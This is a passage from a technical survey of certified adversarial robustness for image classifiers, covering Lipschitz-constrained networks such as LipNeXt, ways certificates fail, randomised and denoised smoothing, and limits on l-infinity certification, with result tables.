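Most of the computational requirements in this table come from Prach and colleagues. After training, the user can store the converted weights, so most of these layers run about as fast as an ordinary convolution. SOC is the main exception because it must sum its series on every image. Training times differ widely. Araujo and colleagues report 52 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 for a SOC network with 27 million parameters and 20 seconds for an SLL network with 41 million.

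The activations between linear layers matter too. ReLU has a constant of 1, but it discards part of the signal by setting negative entries to zero, turning (−1, 3) into (0, 3). GroupSort instead sorts the entries within small groups, turning (−1, 3) into (3, −1). Because this only rearranges the entries, it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradients that pass back through it. The version with groups of two, called MaxMin or MinMax, is common in these networks and takes almost no computation. Prach and colleagues found that adding MaxMin between SLL layers improved accuracy, even though those layers already contain a ReLU. But it cannot replace the ReLU inside an SLL layer, because the proof above does not hold for sorting.

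### Scaling to a billion parameters

LiResNet was the first network with deterministic ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet, where it reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% at 36/255. Besides the linear residual block, it used a new loss called EMMA. The earlier loss acted only on the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, that class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images during the first 100 epochs. EMMA instead raises the logit of every wrong class by the most that class could gain on the correct one within the currently certified radius or the target radius, whichever is smaller.

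BRONet followed in 2025 with orthogonal convolutions, but it still had fewer than 100 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters by changing how the network learns orthogonal matrices and how it combines information from neighbouring pixels.

LipNeXt does not convert an unconstrained matrix at every step. It starts with an orthogonal matrix X and updates X itself:

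1. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would make X non-orthogonal.
2. It turns the remaining part into a small skew-symmetric matrix A and multiplies X by the exponential of A, which is always orthogonal.
3. It approximates the exponential by I + A + A²/2, with one or two more terms if A is larger. Large networks need small learning rates, so A is usually small enough for this to work.
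4. Once per epoch, it replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which removes the accumulated error.

Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. The optimiser also averages recent updates. Removing either this averaging or the correction in step 4 lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

The second change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it merely shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some channels. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without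 the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

These operations are simple enough that the network can be trained in bfloat16, a fast 16-bit number format in which LiResNet sometimes overflowed. On ImageNet, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters.

The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages as listed by Hu and colleagues. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

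| CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (corrected) | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
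| BRONet, generated data | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt has the same clean accuracy as BRONet at about the same size, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 3.4 points higher. Without generated data, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255, but less accurate at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated data, though its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than LipNeXt's.

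| ImageNet | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, generated data | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated data. When BRONet uses generated data, LipNeXt leads by only half a point, with more than twenty times as many parameters. Generated data might also help LipNeXt on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues report no such result.

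They trained separate networks for an ℓ2 radius of 1. The larger one reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, but its clean accuracy was 41.0%, so the 57.0% and the 22.4% come from different networks. The 8-point gain is also measured against LiResNet, a much smaller model, because there is no BRONet result at this radius.

In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy improved much more with width than with depth. Raising the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a depth of 32 layers increased certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Raising the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048 channels increased it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

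### How a certificate can fail

A Lipschitz certificate is guaranteed to hold only if L is at least as large as the network's Lipschitz constant. The most common way to estimate a layer's spectral norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, rescaling it to length 1 each time. The estimate is ‖Wv‖₂. Since the spectral norm is the largest value of ‖Wv‖₂ over all v of length 1, the estimate approaches it from below. Dividing a layer's weights by this estimate can therefore leave the layer with a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1.

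Small errors multiply across layers. If the estimate is too low and each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.01³², or about 1.37. A claimed radius of 36/255 would then be a guaranteed radius of only about 26/255. More iterations reduce the error, but the estimate still gives no guarantee.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of W from above. It replaces W with WᵀW and repeats this on the result. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates. After n steps, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, raised to the power 1/2ⁿ, is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. A defender can train with power iteration for speed and use Gram iteration to compute the final certificates.

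Errors in code can also invalidate a proof. The original SLL implementation added 10⁻⁶ to q_i to avoid dividing by zero, which made T too small, so the layer no longer had a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1. Araujo and colleagues published a correction after Kai Hu, first author of the LiResNet and LipNeXt papers, reported the error. For their largest network on CIFAR-10, the correction lowered certified accuracy from 51.3% to about 47% at 108/255, and from 27.3% to about 21% at radius 1. After the correction, SLL no longer beat AOL at 72/255 or 108/255. AutoAttack did not reveal the error, because accuracy under attack was still higher than the incorrect certified accuracy.

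Even when the Lipschitz constant and the code are correct, rounding can make a certificate false, because proofs of robustness normally assume exact real numbers while networks run in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding could make a formally verified certifier issue false certificates, even though the certifier computes its own bounds exactly. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual radii.

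The result was different when an attacker chose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and set the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the network, and biases do not affect Lipschitz constants. In 32-bit floating point, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the cancellation. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ℓ2 radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. A certificate that ignores rounding is therefore unreliable for a network downloaded from a stranger.

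To account for rounding error, Murray bounds it at the image and at every point within the radius, then subtracts both bounds from the margin before certifying. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 57.7% clean accuracy, certified accuracy at radius 0.141 fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% when Murray tightened the bounds with measurements from a 64-bit run. These tests used only dense networks, and the method could certify nothing at 16-bit precision. The bfloat16 format keeps even fewer significant digits, so a radius certified in real arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in bfloat16.

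### How much the certificate misses in ℓ2

Araujo and colleagues attacked their SLL networks with AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 radii as their certificates. They reported that accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.5, 9.6, 14.1 and 21.7 points at 36, 72, 108 and 255/255. Those figures need care, because they come from the networks with the faulty code and do not all match the paper's own main results. For the largest network, the results are:

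| ℓ2 radius | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original code | 70.3 | 65.4 | 60.2 | 39.4 |
| Certified, original code | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| Difference | 4.5 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Certified, corrected code | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |

The reported gaps of 9.6 and 14.1 points match those calculated using certified results from networks trained with a different loss setting, so the comparison may have mixed two sets of networks. Araujo and colleagues did not publish attack results for the corrected code. The safest reading is that the gap is about 5 points at 36/255 and grows with the radius. BRONet's gap also grows with the radius.

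We would expect a global Lipschitz constant to produce a growing gap. The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the edge of the ball, so any overestimate of that rate matters more as the radius grows. Adversarial examples that the attack missed may also account for part of the gap. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, the real-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of predictions as stable, whether or not they were correct. Attacks changed at least 33.4%, which leaves 20.5% undecided.

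A local Lipschitz constant, which holds only near one image, can be smaller than the global constant and so certify a larger radius. But the certifier has to compute it again for every image. Araujo and colleagues found that one such method took 41 minutes on four GPUs for the Tiny-ImageNet validation set, while SLL took 8 seconds.

### ℓ∞ attacks on ℓ2 Lipschitz networks

As with linear classifiers, a limit on the gradient's ℓ2 norm is a much looser limit on its ℓ1 norm, and so on the effect of an ℓ∞ attack. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at ℓ∞ 8/255 by conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 would need a margin of about 2.46 to certify that radius, four times the margin in the cat example.

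The conversion probably understates such a network's ℓ∞ robustness at small radii. The large BRONet's certificates at ℓ2 radius 108/255 guarantee 42.5% accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 1.95/255, but the network kept 68.8% accuracy when Lai and colleagues ran ℓ∞ AutoAttack on it at 2/255. Its accuracy fell to 21.0% at 8/255.

A verifier that works directly in ℓ∞ can sometimes prove more than converting an ℓ2 certificate does. Murray compared the two approaches on the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the certified ℓ2 ball, using DeepPoly, a verifier that tracks bounds on every neuron. Ignoring rounding, DeepPoly verified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, compared with 36.0% for the Lipschitz certificate. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, DeepPoly verified 49.4%, compared with 79.5% for the Lipschitz certificate.

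## Certifying an ℓ2 radius by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and can certify the most common class. It works with any network, whereas a Lipschitz certificate needs a network built for the purpose. However, it takes thousands of runs per image, and there is a small probability that a certificate is wrong.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

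For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every entry of the image, the smoothed classifier g built from a base classifier f is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Suppose f returns "cat" on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above 1/2. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns "cat" everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

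R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard Gaussian lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With the same σ, the radius is 1.16 when p is 0.99 and only 0.13 when p is 0.6.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that could have produced the share p:

1. The attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
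2. We know only that f returns "cat" on a share p of the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the f that loses the most votes after the move. It is a linear classifier whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ.
3. Measured along δ, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The boundary must therefore lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image.
4. After a move of length r towards the boundary, the share of "cat" votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

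Only the length of δ appears in the result, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. The certified set is therefore an ℓ2 ball. The number of entries d does not appear either. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, but its component along any one direction is typically about 0.25, and only that component helps against a perturbation in that direction. (An ℓ∞ attacker can use much longer perturbations as d grows, which is why smoothing does not extend well to ℓ∞.)

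### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with their usual settings, is:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, with a failure probability α of 0.001. This bound is the p in the formula.
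4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The pilot samples must be separate from the main ones, because using the same votes to choose the winning class and estimate its share would tend to overestimate that share.

If the candidate wins 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. If it wins 900 of 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. The sample size also affects how large a majority the candidate needs to avoid an abstention, which is about 50,490 votes out of 100,000 but 66 out of 100. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as an error.

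The failure probability applies to each image separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this on ImageNet and found that the correction made a negligible difference.

Certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Returning a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds, because 100 votes are often enough to show a clear winner. But with 100 votes the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% for 1,000 votes and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which can bring the vote so close to a tie that a user with limited samples gets no answer. The certificate rules out a change in the true majority, but it doesn't guarantee that a small sample will find that majority.

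### The ceiling set by sampling

The largest possible certificate comes from a unanimous vote. If the candidate's true share is p, the probability that all n votes agree is pⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, so p = α^(1/n), and no radius can exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is at most 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This limit applies even if the classifier returns the same class for every input and its true radius is therefore infinite.

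| Main samples (α = 0.001) | Ceiling | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

A reader who knows σ, the number of samples and α can use the table to check published results. A non-zero certified accuracy at a radius above the ceiling is impossible if the stated settings are correct. The main results table of Cohen and colleagues contains one such entry. It lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50, but their stated settings allow no radius above 1.91, and reaching 2.0 would take about 218,000 samples. The 19% most likely belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.00, in which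 case the clean accuracy beside it should be 44%, not 57%.

The check also works when a paper does not state σ. If Salman and colleagues used 100,000 samples to get 24% certified accuracy at radius 1.75 on CIFAR-10, their σ must have been at least 0.46.

Certification is slow on ImageNet, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 test images. An accuracy near 50% therefore has a standard error of about two percentage points, and small differences between methods on ImageNet may be noise.

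In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of the sampling. They run the network once, approximate it near the image by a linear function, and use this to estimate how noise would spread the logits. They then sample from the approximate distribution and compute a confidence bound in the usual way. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. But the bound accounts only for error in sampling the approximation, not for the difference between the approximation and the network's real votes. The linear approximation also assumes short noise vectors, while noise at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 14. The resulting radius is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven radius for g.

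### Getting a network to classify noisy images

The theorem holds for any f, but a certificate is useful only if f usually labels noisy images correctly. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, and Lin and colleagues show that its certified accuracy drops sharply as a result. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images. They found that training worked best with the same σ as the vote, and that too little noise hurt more than too much.

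Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. For each training image, they used gradients averaged over several noisy copies to search for a perturbation that makes the smoothed classifier fail. They then trained f on noisy copies of the perturbed image. An ordinary attack on f might instead find a weakness that the smoothed classifier's vote would outweigh. This training more than doubled certified accuracy at radius 1.75 on CIFAR-10. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the resulting ℓ2 radii as the best of their time.

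Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier as it is and places a denoiser in front of it. The base classifier f is then the two networks together, and since f can be anything, the certificate remains valid. The first denoisers needed training for this purpose. Carlini and colleagues replaced them with a diffusion model, an image generator that has already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the steps:

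1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and rescale the result to the range that the diffusion model expects.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, set to the time step whose noise level matches σ.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary pretrained classifier.

Running a diffusion model in the usual way takes many steps, and according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the computation required grows with the starting time step. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a single denoising step instead, which reduces the computation needed to produce the 10,000 denoised copies for each certificate.

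They tested this approach on ImageNet with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. At σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. The corresponding figures for Cohen and colleagues were 49% and 37%. The improvement is not due to the denoiser alone, because the newer system uses much larger networks.

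On CIFAR-10, how denoised smoothing compares with the older method, adversarial training, depends on the radius. At radius 0.5, denoised smoothing had a certified accuracy of 57.0%, about the same as the 58% that Salman and colleagues achieved with adversarial training. At radius 1.75, it had only 7.3%, compared with their 24%.

### Choosing the noise for each image

A small σ gives high accuracy at small radii but limits certification to a low maximum radius, and a large σ does the reverse. The best σ also differs between images, but trying several values on each image and keeping the largest radius invalidates the proof. A slightly altered image might receive a different σ, and its label would then come from a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate does not cover.

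Sun and colleagues proved that the choice may vary between images as long as it stays constant throughout the certified ball. Their dual smoothing method uses two votes to ensure this:

1. The first vote chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. It is itself a smoothed classifier, so it comes with a radius within which the choice cannot change.
2. The second vote classifies the image with the chosen σ and has its own certified radius.
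3. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each vote may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α.

To train the network that chooses σ, they tried each candidate σ on every training image with only 100 samples and recorded the resulting radii. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for one vote. Multiscale smoothing, the main competitor in their tests, took 20.2 seconds. It tries fixed noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that certifies the image.

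All results below come from Sun and colleagues and use 10,000 samples. They fine-tuned part of each adaptive system but used the fixed-noise classifiers without fine-tuning them. "Clean" means correct without abstaining.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoised, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
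| Denoised, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Multiscale | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

| ImageNet | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoised, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
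| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zeros are all at radii above the 3.2σ ceiling. Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing is 8.2 percentage points worse.

Fixed noise is a harder baseline to beat. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.5 is more accurate than dual smoothing on clean images and at every radius up to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing beats the best fixed σ only at the two largest radii in the table. The advantage of dual smoothing is that one system gives moderate results across the whole range of radii, but a defender who has chosen a radius will usually do better with a single σ suited to it.

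The first vote can also determine which of several networks to use, each trained separately for one noise level. Sun and colleagues found that using stronger networks at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 improved the combined system.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead adapt to the image during denoising. They treat each denoising step as a noisy measurement of the input and add up how much all the steps could reveal about it. The rules for adding this up come from differential privacy, a theory that limits how far one input can affect the distribution of an output. The total limits how much a perturbation can change the result. They report higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet with one way of guiding the denoiser.

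*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to ℓ2 certification. Smoothing certifies far more images on ImageNet, where denoised smoothing reached 52.4% at radius 1.0 and the best LipNeXt network reached 22.4%. The results are closer on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt with generated data certified 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42) with 92.7% clean accuracy, and denoised smoothing certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 with 86.6% clean accuracy. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and Zhang and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for real-time use.

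### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

Smoothing and Lipschitz constraints can also work together. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most σ²L² under Gaussian noise. A base network with a small Lipschitz constant therefore gives similar scores on different noisy copies of an image, so the certifier can estimate their average more precisely from the same number of samples.

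Yes-or-no votes discard much of this benefit, since a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both count as one vote. Delattre and colleagues instead average scores between 0 and 1. The same radius formula applies to the average, though the certificate then covers the class with the highest average score, which may not be the class with the most votes. They use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts a correction from the average of

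√(2S · ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

where S is the variance of the sampled scores. Suppose 10,000 scores average 0.95 with a variance of 0.01. The correction is 0.0057, and at σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.80. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, subtracts 0.0186 and gives 0.74. But if 95% of ordinary yes-or-no votes went to the same class, the standard procedure would also give a radius of about 0.79. So the Bernstein bound brings little by itself over counting votes. A larger gain requires scores that vary less or favour the top class more strongly, and the method tunes how logits become scores to achieve this. Delattre and colleagues reported state-of-the-art certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2023.

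Its successor, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025), uses the Lipschitz constant in the radius formula. The worst-case f in the standard proof jumps from one class to another at a flat boundary. The output of a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot jump like this, so its smoothed version loses votes more slowly than in that worst case, and the true radius is larger. The improvement is greatest when the vote is close and σ is small.

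It is difficult to find a constant that is both small and proven. For a ResNet-110, an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' constants was between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹² at every level of training noise, which is too large to be useful. A search by gradient ascent near the test images found local constants of 235 without noise in training, 25 with σ = 0.25, and 3.8 with σ = 1.0. But such a search can miss the steepest direction, so it gives no upper limit. Delattre and colleagues used estimates of this kind for the larger radii they plotted in 2025, which they present as an explanation of the gap, not as certificates.

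### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

An attack on g has to change the outcome of a vote. Individual votes switch abruptly between classes and provide no useful gradient, so attackers use a smoother substitute. Cohen and colleagues used the average loss of f over noisy copies of the image. At each of 20 steps, their ℓ2 attack drew 1,000 copies, averaged the gradients, moved the image a distance of 0.1, and pulled it back into the allowed ball if necessary, which took 20,000 gradient computations per image. Raising the average loss doesn't always take votes from the correct class, because the attack can raise the loss on copies that f already labels wrongly. Cohen and colleagues noted this mismatch and left stronger attacks to others.

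In 2025, Delattre and colleagues compared certificates with a 40-step ℓ2 PGD attack on a LiResNet for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy, and their Lipschitz-based estimate was closer to the accuracy under attack. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has three possible causes.

Sampling reduces the certified radius most for confident predictions. In the earlier example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the reduction is only 0.01, but when the vote is unanimous, sampling limits the radius to the ceiling. The LiResNet experiment used σ = 0.12 and 10,000 samples, and with its Bernstein bound no image could have a certified radius above about 0.34. Any image that survived attacks beyond that distance necessarily added to the gap.

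Loose theory matters most for close votes. The usual formula assumes that every vote against the winner goes to a single rival. The full theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses the runner-up's actual share p_B:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, a winner with 60% and a runner-up with 10% give a radius of 0.38 under this formula and 0.13 under the usual one. But the certifier has to bound the share of every possible runner-up, and dividing the failure probability among 1,000 ImageNet classes weakens each bound. Delattre and colleagues reduce this effect by merging unlikely classes, typically leaving three to five groups.

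Neither formula accounts for the shape of f, and this can make a radius arbitrarily small. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f returns the wrong class only inside a narrow band. At the centre of the band, just under half of the noisy copies land inside it, so the certified radius is almost zero. That share is lower everywhere else, so g returns the same class at every point.

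The third cause is weak attacks. The PGD test on LiResNet did not attack the smoothed classifier directly, and Delattre and colleagues say its accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Well below the ceiling, the gap comes from both loose theory and a weak attack, but how much each contributes is unknown. A stronger attack on the smoothed classifier itself would help to measure this.

Both of these attacks were in ℓ2, so they provide little evidence about a smoothed classifier's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack. Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ gives a lower bound on that accuracy, but the sampling ceiling often makes the bound zero. On CIFAR-10, covering ℓ∞ 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which is larger than σ = 0.25 can certify with any of the sample sizes in the table. On ImageNet, covering ℓ∞ 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, so with 100,000 samples σ would have to be at least 1.6.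 Based on the certificates alone, the denoised CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 could therefore have a true robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 anywhere between 0% and roughly its clean accuracy of 86.6%. Supporting a claim about ℓ∞ robustness would require an ℓ∞ attack on the full vote, with gradients averaged over many noisy copies.

### Using the base classifier without the vote

Running f once on the original image takes less computation than voting, but it leaves the prediction uncertified because the certificate covers only g. The prediction may also be less accurate if f was trained only on noisy images, since a clean image is unlike any of its training data.

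The fall in ResNet-110's estimated local Lipschitz constant from 235 to 25 suggests that training with noise makes f smoother. But even if 25 were a proven limit on how fast the class probabilities can change, it would certify a fully confident prediction only within a radius of 1/(√2 · 25), or about 0.028. A unanimous vote over noisy copies of the image, at the same noise level, certifies a radius of 0.95.

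Running f once on a noisy copy gives a weaker guarantee than the full vote. If the true share of "cat" votes is 0.9, a single run returns "cat" with probability 0.9. After a perturbation of length 0.3, with σ = 0.5, the proof still guarantees a probability of at least 0.75. At the edge of the certified radius it guarantees only 0.5, so a single run may return a different class half the time, even where the full vote is certain to return "cat".

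## Certifying an ℓ∞ radius directly

Many researchers certify an ℓ∞ radius directly, which avoids the factor of √d lost in converting an ℓ2 certificate. On CIFAR-10, networks built or trained for this purpose reach certified accuracies of about 65% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 and 40% at 8/255, but their clean accuracies are only 79% and 55%, respectively. Randomised smoothing scales to ImageNet, but designing it for ℓ∞ brings almost no gain, because noise that protects against ℓ∞ perturbations must be very large.

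### Why other kinds of noise do not help smoothing

Suppose the certifier adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d entries, and the base classifier f sums the entries and compares the total with a threshold. The noise partly cancels in the sum, so the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every entry by ε in the same direction, which moves the total by dε. This shift is larger than the typical noise in the total once ε exceeds roughly σ/√d. Kumar and colleagues use this classifier in their proof. The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian.

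A more general result covers noise that is not independent between pixels. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider noise η that protects every possible base classifier against ℓp perturbations of size ε, whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. They prove that for p > 2, at least 99% of the entries must satisfy

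E[η_i²] ≥ C · d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1 − δ)/δ²

where C is a constant. For ℓ∞, the variance per entry must therefore grow in proportion to dε². For ℓ2, the power of d is zero and the noise can stay the same at any resolution. The main steps of the proof are:

1. If the vote is safe for every f, then no f can distinguish the noise from a shifted copy of it with an advantage greater than δ.
2. The noise must therefore be spread out along the direction of the shift, over a distance that grows with the length of the shift.
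3. The ℓ∞ ball reaches an ℓ2 distance of √d · ε in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. The noise has to be spread out in all of them, which requires a total variance of order d²ε², or dε² per entry.
4. Removing the entry with the largest variance and repeating the argument shows that the noise cannot be concentrated in a few pixels.

For ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, √d · ε is 6.1, about six times the full range from black to white. The bound also depends on a constant, and Blum and colleagues give a version for the total variance with an explicit constant of 1/800. The table compares the resulting minimum with the minimum implied by Kumar and colleagues' bound and with the amount of Gaussian noise that is enough. All values are standard deviations per entry on a scale where the pixel range is 1, and the vote is between two classes.

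| Vote (%) | Minimum for any noise | Minimum for independent noise | Enough with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 48 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| 95 to 5 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 2.0 |

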